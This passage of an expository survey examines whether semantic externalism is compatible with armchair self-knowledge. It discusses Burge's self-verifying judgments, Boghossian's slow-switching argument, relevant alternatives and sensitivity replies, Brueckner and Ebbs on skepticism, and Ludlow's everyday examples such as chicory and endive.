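Kraay thinks Burge's account is consistent but explains very little. People seem to have direct knowledge of a great many of their beliefs, hopes and past thoughts, and self-verifying judgments cover almost none of them. Someone could even go through life without ever making such a judgment. In 1996 Burge wrote that these judgments make up "a significant segment of our everyday mental activity", but two years later he called them a small subclass of the self-knowledge on which people have special authority. According to Kraay, nobody can settle how common they are, because outsiders cannot observe them and anyone who looks inward to count them will probably produce more.

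Kraay considers an attempt to extend the guarantee to attitudes. Someone who doubts that arugula is tasty can judge "I doubt that arugula is tasty", and the doubt seems to be part of what she judges. Kraay replies that her judgment has to include the thought that arugula is tasty but not an actual doubt about it, so she can judge that she doubts it when she doesn't. The philosopher Sven Bernecker accepts that the guarantee doesn't cover attitudes, and regards direct access to them as a Cartesian superstition that we should give up. Kraay compares this to becoming a skeptic because one argument against skepticism has failed.

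An anonymous referee gave Burge a better defense, which Kraay reports in a note. Burge set out to show that externalism is compatible with armchair self-knowledge, and even one small class of judgments that people can know from the armchair is enough to show that. Kraay concedes that Burge achieved this but considers the aim too modest, because most people in the debate believe they know far more about their own minds.

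The referee's defense answers the most sweeping incompatibilist claim, that externalism rules out all armchair knowledge of content. But it is little help to someone who wants to know whether she can trust her sense of what she believes and wants. The defense also assumes that self-verifying judgments are knowledge, which Boghossian doubts too. One of his reasons is that Oscar cannot say later what he was thinking, which Boghossian takes to show that Oscar never knew. There is also a more general reason for doubt, which has nothing to do with memory.

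### Why true may not be enough

A judgment can be certain to be true without being knowledge. Someone who correctly guesses the answer to a hard multiplication problem doesn't know the answer, even though her belief could not have been false, since truths of arithmetic hold in all circumstances.

If she had guessed at a different problem, she would probably have been wrong. Oscar's judgment would still have been right if he had been having a different thought, because it would have attributed that thought to him instead. Gibbons and others therefore argue that self-verifying judgments are knowledge because the way people form them is perfectly reliable. This argument will satisfy philosophers who think reliability is what turns true belief into knowledge. Boghossian sympathizes with the opposing view that people must also have reasons they can recognize as good.

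A closer comparison is "I am here now". *Content and Self-Knowledge* gives it as an example of a judgment that is true and justified as soon as someone makes it, even though the person might have been somewhere else. She needs no evidence about where she is. Suppose Oscar wakes on his first morning on Twin Earth and thinks "I am here now". He would be right wherever the operative had taken him, but he does not know which planet he is on. Perhaps he also can't be wrong when he thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", but learns just as little about what he is thinking.

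Burge can reply that the two judgments are less alike than they seem. Oscar's "here" picks out wherever he is, so he can use it correctly in a place he knows nothing about. But he had to acquire his water concept through years of contact with XYZ before he could use it. When he thinks that water is wet, he also has many related beliefs, such as that water puts out fires and that he should bring some on a long walk. He can use his judgment about what he is thinking to work out what else he should believe or do, while he can infer almost nothing from "I am here now."

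Parent and Goldberg suggest another requirement, on which a self-verifying judgment counts as knowledge if the person is also aware, when making it, that it verifies itself. Someone who understands Burge's argument could then give a reason for trusting her judgment, which might satisfy philosophers who demand reasons. But people who have never thought about the matter would not have this kind of knowledge, and theirs is the everyday self-knowledge the theory was supposed to protect.

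### Burge's argument from critical reasoning

Burge's own answer relies on a distinction between two ways someone can have a right to a belief. A person has a justification, in his sense, when she can give good reasons for the belief. She has an entitlement when she forms the belief using abilities that are working properly, even if she can't give any reasons. Begby notes that this allows young children and some animals to know things, because they can see what is in front of them even though they can't defend what they believe. Burge thinks adults are entitled to many of their beliefs in the same way.

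In *Our Entitlement to Self-Knowledge* (1996), Burge asks what entitles people to judgments about their own minds. He finds the answer in critical reasoning, in which people consider their reasons as reasons and ask how good they are. Suppose Oscar believes that a stream is safe to drink from because a neighbor told him so. He then remembers that the neighbor was only guessing, and he gives up the belief. To do this, he has to recognize that he holds the belief and that it is based on what the neighbor said.

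Larkin quotes and reconstructs Burge's argument in *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*. Critical reasoning requires judgments about one's own thoughts. If people were not entitled to those judgments, reviewing their reasons could not make their reasoning more reasonable. But it does, so they must be entitled to them. This defense is much broader than the one Burge gave in 1988. Burge says explicitly that the entitlement must cover not only passing thoughts but also beliefs, intentions and wants, which are among the cases Boghossian accused him of leaving out.

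The broader entitlement doesn't make judgments about beliefs infallible, but Burge claims that they are immune to brute error, meaning that they can be false only if something is wrong with how the person's mind is working. He argues that when someone finds a fault in her own reasons, she immediately has a reason to change her mind. If she had merely observed the belief in herself, as a doctor might learn about it from a patient's file, she would first need assurance that her observation was accurate. Kate's case challenges Burge's claim, because she is wrong about her own attitude after reasonably trusting an expert. Burge would have to say that his claim doesn't cover judgments that people accept on someone else's word.

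Larkin thinks Burge's argument proves too much. Suppose a woman judges, in the course of critical reasoning, that she believes there is a table in front of her. On Burge's view, her judgment can play its part in that reasoning only if she actually has this belief, so her reasoning requires the belief about the table as well as the judgment about her mind. If people have a right to whatever their critical reasoning requires, she has a right to believe there is a table in front of her without having looked.

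Burge's wording, in the passages that Larkin quotes, suggests a way out. He says only that the judgment about the belief must be reasonable. Critical reasoning can work perfectly well when the belief itself is unreasonable, and one of its main purposes is to find such beliefs. The woman's reasoning requires her to have the belief about the table, but not to have any right to it.

Burge also holds that Oscar keeps his entitlement throughout the switch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it may not be obvious why he would. Cynthia Macdonald, in *Externalism and Authoritative Self-Knowledge* (1998), describes the entitlement as environmentally neutral, which suggests an explanation. Oscar's right to his judgments never depended on information about the local liquid, so he doesn't lose that right when the liquid changes without his knowledge.

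### Peacocke's objection

In a 1996 reply to Burge, Christopher Peacocke asked whether people are entitled to judgments about their own thoughts because critical reasoning relies on those judgments, or whether critical reasoning can rely on them because people are already entitled to them. This dilemma resembles one in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them.

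The second answer seems more natural. A court can reasonably rely on an eyewitness because she was in a position to see what happened, and the court's need for her testimony doesn't put her in that position. If self-knowledge is similar, Burge has shown that people have a right to these judgments but hasn't explained where that right comes from. Larkin makes a related point about the simplest version of Burge's argument. It leaves open the possibility that people have this right because a reliable mechanism produces the judgments, which Burge does not want to say.

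Burge could answer that he defines an entitlement as the status of someone who operates properly under the norms of reason, and that critical reasoning is one way of operating under them. On this view, once we have described the part these judgments play in critical reasoning, we have said what the entitlement consists in, and no further fact needs explaining. This makes the argument consistent, but anyone who shares Peacocke's intuition will still want to know what makes the judgments good enough to play that part.

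Peacocke's own explanation is that someone who reports a thought redeploys the concepts that the thought contains. Burge also used this idea in 1998, and it is close to the reason he gave in 1988 for saying that the content of a thought and the content of the report cannot differ. Burge could accept Peacocke's order of explanation and keep his argument about critical reasoning as evidence that people have the entitlement.

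Burge needs this explanation because an incompatibilist can accept everything he says about critical reasoning, agree that people must therefore know their own minds, and conclude that externalism is false. To block that conclusion, Burge has to show how people could know their thoughts if externalism were true. Redeployment explains how they could know the content of a thought they are having now, but not how they know that they believe or want something, so it supports only part of the entitlement Burge claimed in 1996.

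### Knowing that, and knowing what

Even if Oscar's judgment is knowledge, he may not know what he is thinking. Parent distinguishes knowing *that* one is thinking that water is wet from knowing *what* one is thinking. If a friend you trust shows you a sentence in Hungarian, which you don't speak, and tells you it is true, you know that it is true but not what it means. Oscar may be in a similar position. He can be certain that "I am thinking that water is wet" is true whenever he thinks it, whichever of the two contents the sentence has.

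Oscar is better off than someone looking at a sentence in an unknown language, because he can say a lot about what he means by "water" and can use the word to ask for a drink or warn a child away from a pond. Quassim Cassam has nevertheless suggested that a traveler in Oscar's position doesn't understand his own thoughts well enough to know them. But by t2 Oscar understands the word about as well as his neighbors, who have lived on Twin Earth all their lives and never studied chemistry. If he doesn't know what he is thinking because he couldn't say what the liquid is made of, then neither do they, and neither did anyone on Earth in 1750.

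Parent's solution is that whether someone counts as knowing what something is depends on the purpose of the question. For example, a guest may know who her host is well enough to thank her for dinner, but not well enough to tell the host apart from the host's identical twin. It would be pointless to insist that the guest simply does or doesn't know who the host is.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Parent applies this to Oscar. If a skeptic challenges Oscar to name anything he knows for certain, he can answer that he is thinking that water is wet, and for that purpose he knows what he is thinking. If the purpose is to say whether he is having a water thought or a twater thought, he doesn't know, and repeating the judgment more carefully won't help.

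## Whether knowing a thought requires telling it apart from its twin

Long after the move, Oscar thinks about twater and reports his thought correctly. But he can't tell this thought from the one he would have had on Earth. Boghossian's best-known argument is meant to show that, in some circumstances, someone who can't tell two thoughts apart doesn't know which one he is thinking, even if his report is true.

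### Counterfeits that might exist and counterfeits nearby

Boghossian begins with a swift argument that he thinks fails.

1. To know that he is thinking about water, Oscar must know that his thought involves the concept of water and not the concept of twater.
2. Which concept it involves depends on which liquid was usually around him when he had such thoughts.
3. He can find that out only by investigating his surroundings.
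4. Therefore, he can't know from the armchair that he is thinking about water.

His example of the dime shows that the mistake is in the first step. To know that she is holding a dime, a woman has to be able to rule out only some of the other possibilities, called the relevant alternatives. Where nobody makes fake dimes, she can ignore the possibility that hers is fake. Similarly, someone who has never left Earth can ignore the possibility that they are thinking about twater.

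Suppose, though, that her town is full of fake dimes. Her coin is genuine, but she could easily have picked up a fake and believed the same thing about it. Most people would then say she doesn't know that she is holding a dime, even if she has never heard of the fakes. Boghossian argues in *Content and Self-Knowledge* that slow switching puts the traveler in a similar position.

1. The traveler has moved between Earth and Twin Earth several times without knowing it, staying long enough each time to acquire the local concepts.
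2. He is now on Twin Earth and thinks "I have arthritis." If externalism is true, his thought involves the concept of tharthritis.
3. Because of his moves, the possibility that his thought involves the concept of arthritis is a relevant alternative.
4. He knows what he is thinking only if he can rule out this alternative.
5. He can't rule it out by introspection. He would have to reason from evidence about his surroundings, which he doesn't have.
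6. Therefore, he doesn't know what he is thinking.

Boghossian tells the story on the replacement view, so one can object that a man on Twin Earth no longer has the concept of arthritis and can't consider the possibility he is supposed to rule out. Boghossian answers this in a note to *Content and Self-Knowledge*. Someone who lacks the concept of counterfeit money still doesn't know that a coin is a dime if there are many fakes around. He adds that anyone still worried can tell the story on the addition view instead.

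Boghossian offers this argument as part of his paradox, so he wants readers to solve it rather than accept its conclusion.

### The same difficulty inside the head

The problem remains even if one rejects externalism and holds that content depends only on what is inside the thinker, because Boghossian's point about narrow content and causal roles still applies. If thoughts about water and thoughts about gin differ in their causal roles, a person can know that she is thinking about water only if she can rule out that she is thinking about gin, which is a relevant alternative even for someone who has never travelled between planets. But introspection doesn't show her a thought's causal role, since, as Hume observed, one learns what a thing causes by watching how it behaves over time.

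The gin example raises a different problem from the traveler's. People can tell thoughts about water from thoughts about gin, and the puzzle is how they do it, whereas the traveler can't tell his two thoughts apart. The example is therefore evidence that people don't learn the contents of their thoughts by inspecting them, but it doesn't describe anyone who confuses two thoughts.

Jackman, in *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, gives an example that is closer to the traveler's case. Bert is the patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. Externalists say that he had the concept of arthritis all along and made a mistake. Jackman argues that their opponents typically have to say instead that Bert's concept used to cover ailments of the thigh and changed when he accepted the doctor's correction. Yet if someone asked Bert afterwards whether he had recently had thoughts about a similar ailment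 that was not quite arthritis, he would say no. On their view, he would be wrong about his own recent thoughts, just like the traveler.

Jackman thinks that such changes would be more common than slow switches, because people let experts correct them about most of the words they use. They would also be harder to explain. The traveler is wrong about his past thoughts because he doesn't know that he has moved, but Bert hasn't missed anything going on around him. One reply, from the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, is that people who accept such a correction think they were using a word in a way that made it hard for others to understand them, not that their old belief was false. Jackman finds this implausible as a general account of what people think when corrected.

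Being inside a person doesn't make something easy to recognize either. Dorit Bar-On's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge: Content, Use, and Expression* mentions a diabetic patient who mistakes a change in her blood pressure for a drop in her insulin. So giving up externalism doesn't by itself explain how people know what they are thinking.

### Whether one possible traveler matters

In 1992 Ted Warfield replied that the argument shows very little about ordinary people. Even if the traveler doesn't know what he is thinking, it doesn't follow that someone who has never moved doesn't know either, just as fake dimes in one town don't stop people elsewhere from knowing what is in their pockets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Warfield concludes that externalism neither guarantees armchair self-knowledge nor rules it out.

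This is a good answer to anyone who claims that externalism and armchair self-knowledge can't both be true. Incompatibilists can make the weaker claim that the two are not both true of actual people. Peter Ludlow supports this claim by arguing that unnoticed switches are common. Warfield answered in 1997 that even if they were, the two could still both be true in some other possible world. That is correct, but it would not help externalists who want to know their own minds in this one.

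The philosopher Sanford Goldberg thinks Warfield's reply gives up something important even if nobody has ever been moved. Descartes thought he could know what he was thinking even if a demon was deceiving him about everything outside his mind. If Warfield has to admit that the traveler is ignorant, then a person can lose this knowledge without noticing, because of a fact about the outside world. Self-knowledge would be more like seeing a coin than Descartes supposed. Gibbons similarly describes the argument's intended conclusion as the claim that externalism makes self-knowledge depend more on circumstances than people believed.

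Philosophers also disagree about what makes an alternative relevant. *A Relevant Alternatives Solution to the Bootstrapping and Self-Knowledge Problems* (Bradley 2014) distinguishes views on which relevance depends on the person's physical circumstances, on what is at stake for the person, or on the situation of whoever says that the person knows. Boghossian's argument fits the first view, since he thinks the fake coins matter because they are nearby.

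Contextualists hold the last view. Looking out of the window is normally enough to know that it is raining, but not in a conversation about whether one might be dreaming. Some compatibilists treat the possibility of slow switching like the possibility of dreaming. Raising it in a philosophy seminar may set such a high standard that nobody there counts as knowing their own thoughts, though they can still count as knowing them in ordinary conversation. This may explain why the argument can seem convincing to people who go on trusting their own minds. Contextualism is less helpful in the traveler's case, because his situation is unusual whether or not anyone is discussing it.

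### What it takes to rule something out

Many compatibilists accept that the twin thought can be a relevant alternative but deny that this takes away the traveler's knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Mahmoud Morvarid (2015) among them. Incompatibilists need a principle about knowledge to show that the relevance of the twin thought leaves the traveler ignorant, and there are several candidates.

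Boghossian assumes that the traveler must work out by reasoning which thought he is having. Gibbons argues that you can rule something out without reasoning. You are sitting by a pond in good light and see a duck, unaware that there are decoys nearby. If the decoys are so lifelike that one of them would have fooled you, you don't know that you are looking at a duck. But if they are so crude that you would have recognized one immediately, you do know, even if you never thought about decoys. According to Gibbons, whether you know depends on what you would have believed if a decoy had been in front of you.

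This suggests a test called sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if you would not have held it had it been false. With lifelike decoys around, your belief that you are looking at a duck is not sensitive, because you would have believed the same thing about a decoy. Robert Nozick made sensitivity part of his account of knowledge in 1981.

Oscar's report of his own thought passes this test. He is thinking that twater is wet, and he judges that he is thinking this. If he had been thinking that water is wet instead, he would have reported it in the same words, but his report would have contained the concept of water, because the report takes its content from the thought. So he would not have believed that he was thinking about twater. Kevin Falvey and Joseph Owens gave this reply to Boghossian in 1994, and Gibbons gave a similar one two years later.

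Gibbons also tries to explain why the report would have changed. He thinks a conscious thought causes the person to believe that they are having it and gives that belief its content. So Oscar isn't right by luck, unlike someone who thinks they see a duck and happens to be looking at the only real one among lifelike decoys. But not every way of causing a belief would give it the right content, and Gibbons admits he can't say exactly which ways do.

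Another test is reliability, which a belief passes if the method that produced it tends to produce more true beliefs than false ones. Reliability concerns how well a method works over many cases, whereas sensitivity concerns what someone would have believed about one matter. If people who introspect usually get the contents of their thoughts right, Oscar's report passes this test too.

The sensitivity and reliability tests can give different results. Michaelian (2009), in *Reliabilism and Privileged Access*, points out that psychologists have found many systematic errors in people's reports about their own minds. If Oscar's method is introspection in general, and introspection in general is unreliable, his report fails the reliability test even though it is sensitive. Whether it passes therefore depends on how broadly we describe his method. Michaelian argues that current theories of how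 people attribute mental states to themselves and others give us reason to describe the method in a way that counts it as reliable. Larkin (2002), in *Content Skepticism and Reliable Self-Knowledge*, also recommends that externalists rely on the fact that introspection is reliable, although it might not have been. He thinks this is safer than Burge's claim that judgments about one's own mind are immune to brute error.

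### Is being reliable enough?

Brie Gertler has an example in which someone else's method is just as reliable as introspection. Nora, a neuroscientist of the future, connects her brain and Nick's to a device that makes her believe that Nick is thinking about gin when he is, and prevents her from believing it when he isn't. If reliability is all that matters, Nora knows as well as Nick does that he is thinking about gin. Gertler takes this to show that accounts based only on reliability leave out what is special about knowing one's own mind. Michaelian accepts the result about Nora and concludes that introspection need not be better than every other method. This is a plausible reply to Boghossian, whose argument concerns whether the traveler knows his thought at all, not whether he knows it better than anyone else could.

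A more serious worry is that knowledge may require more than reliability. Boghossian describes Sam, who believes for no good reason that he is clairvoyant. Sam comes to believe that the President is in New York, even though news reports and television pictures all place the President in Washington. In fact, the reports are part of a hoax, the President is in New York, and Sam's clairvoyance is reliable. Many philosophers still think that Sam's belief is unjustified, because it is irrational from his own point of view.

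Unlike Sam, Oscar has no evidence that his report is wrong, but someone could still demand that he have a reason for it that he can recognize. Mulnix, in *Semantic Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and Slow Switching*, argues that if such a reason is required, externalism and self-knowledge are very unlikely to be compatible. She thinks the inner state that justifies a person in believing he has a thought about water must exclude false beliefs, and people on the two planets are in the same inner states. But the person on Twin Earth forms a different belief, about twater, which is also true, so the same inner state is followed by a correct report on both planets.

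Sensitivity may also be too easy to achieve. Oscar's first-morning thought "I am here now" passes the test too, even though he doesn't know which planet he is on. The test shows that he could not easily have been wrong, but critics can reply that they never claimed otherwise.

Gallegos (2015) makes a related criticism in *Why Privileged Self-Knowledge and Content Externalism Are Compatible*. Many philosophers have found ways to block Boghossian's argument, but Gallegos says they have not addressed Boghossian's larger question of under what conditions people can know their own thoughts.

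### Knowing a content and comparing two

Falvey and Owens also distinguish knowing the content of a thought from comparative knowledge, which is knowing whether two of one's thoughts have the same content. Oscar can know that he is thinking that water is wet without knowing whether this is the thought he expressed in the same words when he was twenty. Compatibilists generally concede that externalism rules out comparative knowledge by reflection alone, at least for twin contents.

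Jackman compares knowing your own thoughts to recognizing your parents. You could not tell your parents from their doubles on Twin Earth, but this doesn't matter as long as the doubles stay there. If the doubles began visiting, you might no longer know that the woman at your door was your mother, since you would have believed the same thing about her double. Falvey and Owens can say that Oscar is better off than you would be, because he would not have made a false report if he had been having the other thought.

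The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge* calls the opposing idea a discrimination requirement. It resembles Alvin Goldman's 1976 view that knowing something means being able to distinguish its truth from the relevant alternatives. On this view, Oscar doesn't know what he is thinking if he can't tell by reflection alone which of two thoughts he is having.

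Bar-On argues that this requirement comes from a mistaken picture of self-knowledge, on which people identify their thoughts by recognizable features, as they might identify a red car. She instead compares knowing one's thoughts to judging "I am sitting down." Even if you have an identical twin whom you might confuse with yourself in a photograph, you don't normally make this judgment by noticing that someone is sitting and then working out that it is you rather than your twin. So you can know that you are sitting without being able to tell yourself apart from your twin. Bar-On thinks that people know the contents of their thoughts in a similar way.

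This is a good reason to doubt that all knowledge requires telling things apart. It fits Oscar, who doesn't examine his thought and decide that it looks like a thought about water. But imagine a man with amnesia who knows he has an identical twin and has forgotten which twin he is. He knows that he is sitting, but not which of the two brothers is sitting. Oscar may know what he is thinking in the way this man knows who is sitting, without being able to tell his thought from its twin. A compatibilist will say that this is enough for self-knowledge, and an incompatibilist will say that Oscar must also know which of the two thoughts he is having.

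### An argument from closure

In 1990 Anthony Brueckner gave an argument for skepticism about self-knowledge that doesn't require anyone to move. It relies on closure, the principle that if people know something and can see that a second thing follows from it, they know the second thing too. Jackman quotes the argument, which goes as follows.

1. If a woman knows she is having the thought that water is dripping, she also knows she isn't having the corresponding thought about twater.
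2. She doesn't know she isn't having the thought about twater, because if externalism is true, she could be having it on Twin Earth and notice no difference.
3. Therefore, she doesn't know she is having the thought about water.

The argument resembles a familiar one for skepticism about the outside world. Bradley's example is Bob, who seems to know that he has hands. If he has hands, he is not a brain in a vat with simulated hands. But it seems that he can't know he is not a brain in a vat. Some philosophers conclude that he doesn't know he has hands. Others, following G. E. Moore, say that he knows both things. Bradley prefers to say that Bob knows he has hands but doesn't know that he is not a brain in a vat, because the relevant alternatives change from one claim to the other. To know that he has hands, Bob has to rule out that he has hooks, but to know that he is not a brain in a vat,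 he has to rule out that he is one, which is much harder.

The same reply works against Brueckner's argument. A woman on Earth may have to rule out that she is thinking about gin in order to know that she is thinking about water, but she can ignore the possibility that she is thinking about twater. She has to rule out that possibility to know that she is not thinking about twater. The reply therefore implies that she can know one thing, see that another follows from it, and not know the other, which many philosophers find hard to accept.

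Sensitivity gives a similar result. Suppose that before the move, someone tells Oscar that a liquid made of XYZ exists on another planet. He assumes, correctly, that he has always lived on Earth. He believes that he is thinking that water is wet, and he also believes that he is not thinking about XYZ. Both beliefs are true. If he had lived on Twin Earth and been thinking about XYZ, he would not have had the first belief, because his report would have involved a different concept. But he would still have believed, wrongly, that he was not thinking about XYZ.

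So if sensitivity is the right test, Oscar can know what he is thinking and still not know that he isn't thinking about XYZ. This supports Falvey and Owens's distinction, but only for those willing to give up closure. Someone who wants to keep closure has to reject Brueckner's second premise instead. For example, they might follow Moore and say that Oscar's knowledge of his thought is itself enough for him to know that it isn't about XYZ, though that would make it surprisingly easy for him to learn which liquid he has been drinking.

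### A traveler who has learned of the moves

So far, Oscar has had no reason to doubt his reports. Suppose someone now tells him that he has been moved between Earth and Twin Earth, but not when, or which planet he is on. He thinks "I am thinking that water is wet." He realizes that these words could express either of two thoughts, and he has no way to tell which.

Goldberg argues that Oscar then doesn't know what he is thinking. Goldberg relies on what he calls the principle of knowing identification. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, people don't know the content of what they assert or believe if they recognize more than one relevant interpretation of it and have no basis for choosing between them. The argument concerns only Oscar's present thought, so it needs no premise about how memory works.

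In 1999 Brueckner replied that Oscar still lacks only comparative knowledge. On his view, Oscar can't say whether his thought is the one people have on Earth or the one they have on Twin Earth, but he can make a self-verifying judgment about it. Goldberg answered that Oscar now knows about both interpretations, so even philosophers who think people can usually ignore the twin thought should agree that Oscar can't. Brueckner published a further rebuttal in 2000.

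Telling Oscar about the moves changes only how things look from his point of view. His reports remain as reliable and sensitive as before, since if he had been having the other thought, he would have reported that one correctly too. Anyone who thinks reliability or sensitivity is enough for knowledge should therefore agree with Brueckner, unless they also hold that reasons for doubt can take knowledge away.

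Reasons for doubt often seem to take knowledge away. If a shopkeeper tells a woman that the town is full of fake dimes, she may stop knowing that her coin is genuine, even if the shopkeeper is wrong. But the warning gives her reason to think that her belief about the coin could easily be false. Oscar has learned that his words could have had a different content, which does not give him reason to think that his report could be false. This difference supports Brueckner on whether Oscar knows that he is thinking that water is wet, but it helps much less with whether Oscar knows which liquid he is thinking about.

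Goldberg accepts that his argument doesn't show that externalism and armchair self-knowledge are incompatible in general, because it applies only to people who recognize the other interpretation as relevant. The argument still conflicts with Descartes's view that he could know what he was thinking while seriously considering that he might be wrong about everything else.

### Can the skeptic trust his own words?

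A skeptic may go further and say that any of us could be in the traveler's position, so none of us knows by reflection alone what we are thinking. Gary Ebbs has argued since 1996 that a skeptic who accepts externalism can't justifiably accept the premises of this argument. Brueckner defended the skeptic against him for years. In their exchange in *Debating Self-Knowledge*, both take externalism for granted.

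The skeptic has to apply the argument to himself. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, he must say something like this:

1. If I am on Twin Earth, my words "water is wet" express the thought that twater is wet.
2. If I am on Earth, my words "water is wet" express the thought that water is wet.
3. I can't know from the armchair which of these thoughts my words express.

Ebbs points out that the skeptic uses the words "water is wet" to state his second premise. If the third premise is true, the skeptic doesn't know, without empirical investigation, what thought those words express, so he doesn't know what his second premise means and can hardly be justified in accepting it.

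Brueckner replied in 1997 that the skeptic can see that the second premise is true without knowing exactly what it means. A speaker who says "my words 'water is wet' express the thought that water is wet" is right whatever "water" refers to, so someone on Earth and someone on Twin Earth can both say this truly.

Ebbs answered with a case in which the skeptic lives among lakes of H2O and his word "water" refers to H2O, but his word "Earth" refers to Twin Earth. When he says "If I am on Earth, my words 'water is wet' express the thought that water is wet", he is claiming that on Twin Earth his words would express a thought about H2O. That is false, because on Twin Earth they would express a thought about XYZ. The skeptic can't rule out this situation by reflection alone, so he can't be sure that his second premise is true.

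Brueckner then offered the skeptic a different argument, which reaches the skeptical conclusion whether or not the words "water is wet" express the thought the skeptic believes they express. If they do, the second premise is true and the original argument stands. If they don't, the skeptic is wrong about what he is thinking, so he doesn't know it.

Ebbs replied that the skeptic can no longer claim that his original argument is sound, since he has admitted that one of its premises may be false. Brueckner thought this didn't matter, because the skeptic could rely on the new argument. But the first half of the new argument still uses the premise that the skeptic can't know which thought his words express. Ebbs asked why anyone should accept it. The natural reason is that the words express one thought on Earth and another on Twin Earth, but this reason relies on the claim about Earth that the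 skeptic has admitted may be false. Brueckner responded again, and they did not reach agreement.

Even if Ebbs is right, his objection works best against people who doubt their own thoughts. Boghossian's argument is about a traveler who has been moved. Boghossian can assume that he himself knows what he means by "arthritis" and "tharthritis" and still argue that the traveler doesn't know what he is thinking. Boghossian would have to doubt what his own words mean only if he had reason to think that he might have been moved too.

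## Whether unnoticed shifts happen in ordinary life

Peter Ludlow argued in *Externalism, Self-Knowledge, and the Prevalence of Slow Switching* (1995) that if externalism is true, people can undergo the same kind of change as Oscar by moving to another country, or just by joining a different group of colleagues. This challenges the assumption that most people haven't been through anything like Oscar's switch because it takes a secret government operative to move him.

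### Chicory, endive and pragmatism

Burge had to invent a community that uses "arthritis" more broadly than ours does, but Ludlow's examples come from real communities. "Chicory" and "endive" both name salad greens in British and American English, but the green called "chicory" in one dialect is called "endive" in the other, and vice versa. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people without training can't tell the greens apart.

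Ludlow's traveler, Biff, goes back and forth between the United States and Britain. Suppose he is an American who knows chicory only as a bitter leaf in salads and doesn't know that the British use the word for something else. He settles in London, where he eats what his neighbors call "chicory" and talks with them about it. If the people around him help determine what his thoughts are about, his "chicory" thoughts should eventually come to be about the British plant without his noticing.

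An unnoticed switch could also happen without a trip abroad, as with the word "pragmatism". Different circles of philosophers use it for different but similar theses; one might use it for a theory of truth and another for a method of making ideas clear. A student who changes departments could keep writing about "pragmatism" without noticing that her new colleagues, and eventually she herself, mean something else by it. Many words have several related meanings, and Ludlow thinks opportunities for an unnoticed switch may be just as common.

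Keith Butler added a physical example in 1997, which Jackman quotes. Butler believes that a certain brand of cola has a different composition in Europe than in the United States, but that the difference is too slight for ordinary drinkers to notice. Someone who has spent years in both places should then have two cola concepts without knowing it. Butler thinks the same is true of beers, pizzas and flowers.

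Jackman replies that a brand of cola is whatever a particular company makes, so the European version can be the same brand despite its different formula, and a rival's exact copy would be a different brand. The drinker would undergo a switch only if the European cola came from an unrelated company that had chosen the same name by coincidence, which must be rare. Tap water also varies in composition from town to town, and it is hard to believe that people change what they mean by "water" whenever they move house. Differences in usage are therefore more promising examples for Ludlow than differences in composition.

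### From some people's switches to everyone's thoughts

So far this is an argument about people who move. Ludlow and Butler extend it to people who have never undergone a switch:

1. What many of a person's thoughts are about depends on how the people around them use words.
2. People often move between groups that use a word differently, and don't notice the difference.
3. So the contents of people's thoughts often change without their noticing.
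4. If something happens often, it is a relevant alternative even for people to whom it hasn't happened.
5. People know what they are thinking only if they can rule out the relevant alternatives, and they can't rule out this one from the armchair.
6. Therefore, even people who have never undergone a switch don't know from the armchair what they are thinking.

The fourth step relies on the comparison with fake dimes. Butler argues that if switches are common, any of us could easily have undergone one.

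Those who think a sensitive or reliable report is enough for knowledge will reject the fifth step. But even if we accept it, the argument may support only a narrower conclusion. In a town full of fake dimes, it is harder to know that you are holding a dime, but no harder to know that you are holding a banknote. "Chicory" has a different referent in a neighboring dialect, while "Tuesday" presumably doesn't, so a woman thinking about Tuesday could not easily have been thinking about some other day. She may not know which of her words vary between groups, but this matters no more than whether someone holding a dime has heard of the fakes. The argument then shows at most that people don't know what they are thinking when they use certain words, and that they can't tell by reflection alone which words these are.

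Warfield replied in 1997 that externalism and armchair self-knowledge could still both be true in some other possible world. We can imagine one where everyone stays in one village and uses every word in the same way. Ludlow answered the same year that it would be bad enough if externalists could not know their own minds in the actual world.

Critics of externalism may not need to show that it is incompatible with self-knowledge. Most of them want to show that externalism is false, because people obviously know what they are thinking. It would be enough if externalism and the facts about how people move around together implied that people don't know this. Externalism would then be false even in Warfield's village, since it is supposed to be a truth about what thoughts are, not about how much people travel. But this argument rests on an empirical premise about how often people miss differences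 in usage, which nobody can establish by reflection alone.

### Whether these switches are slow enough

Compatibilists can also object that Biff and the student haven't undergone slow switches. If Biff spends a weekend in London, he is like Oscar on his first morning on Twin Earth, when Oscar's word "water" still referred to H2O. The same is true of a philosopher who attends one seminar on pragmatism at noon and another across town at four.

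It is unclear how long even Oscar would have to stay for his concepts to switch. In *The Slow-switching Slowdown Showdown*, Mandik (2010) sees explaining the rate of a slow switch as a puzzle for externalists. The question is harder for Biff because he never completely leaves his old community. He can phone his sister from London and read American recipes there.

Jackman suggests that a shift depends on how much Biff uses the word. Just being in England will not change his "chicory" thoughts, but they might change if he discusses chicory a lot there and no longer discusses it with Americans. By this standard, what the student means by "pragmatism" might change within a year, since she uses the word every day, while what someone who eats salad twice a month means by "chicory" might never change.

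However, the more people use a word in a new place, the more likely they are to find out that it means something else there. Nothing Oscar does in daily life could reveal that he is drinking XYZ. Biff may not notice anything odd about chopped leaves in a restaurant, but whole heads of chicory and endive look different. A single trip to a greengrocer could end his confusion. Once he knows the difference, he has learned a second meaning for a familiar word, as Americans in Britain do with "chips". Ludlow needs words that people use enough for their referents to change, but not in ways that would expose the difference. This must make unnoticed switches rarer than differences between dialects.

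Jackman thinks that if someone keeps moving between two communities, the word's meaning will probably become indeterminate rather than switch. He also doubts that words for natural kinds change their referents as the traveler's story assumes, and finds it more plausible that they become more general, so that "water" would come to cover both H2O and XYZ. If either happened to Biff's word "chicory", he would not have exchanged one definite concept for another, and it would be less clear which thought he was supposed to be mistaking for which.

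Ludlow's later work suggests that change can be much faster. In *Living Words* (2014), he argues that people adjust the meanings of their words between conversations, and sometimes within one. When strangers on airplanes ask how many books he has written, he says it depends on what they mean by "book". He has edited collections, written a dissertation and published an e-book of about fifty pages, and he can't give a number until they agree which of these count. He calls the temporary languages people build this way microlanguages.

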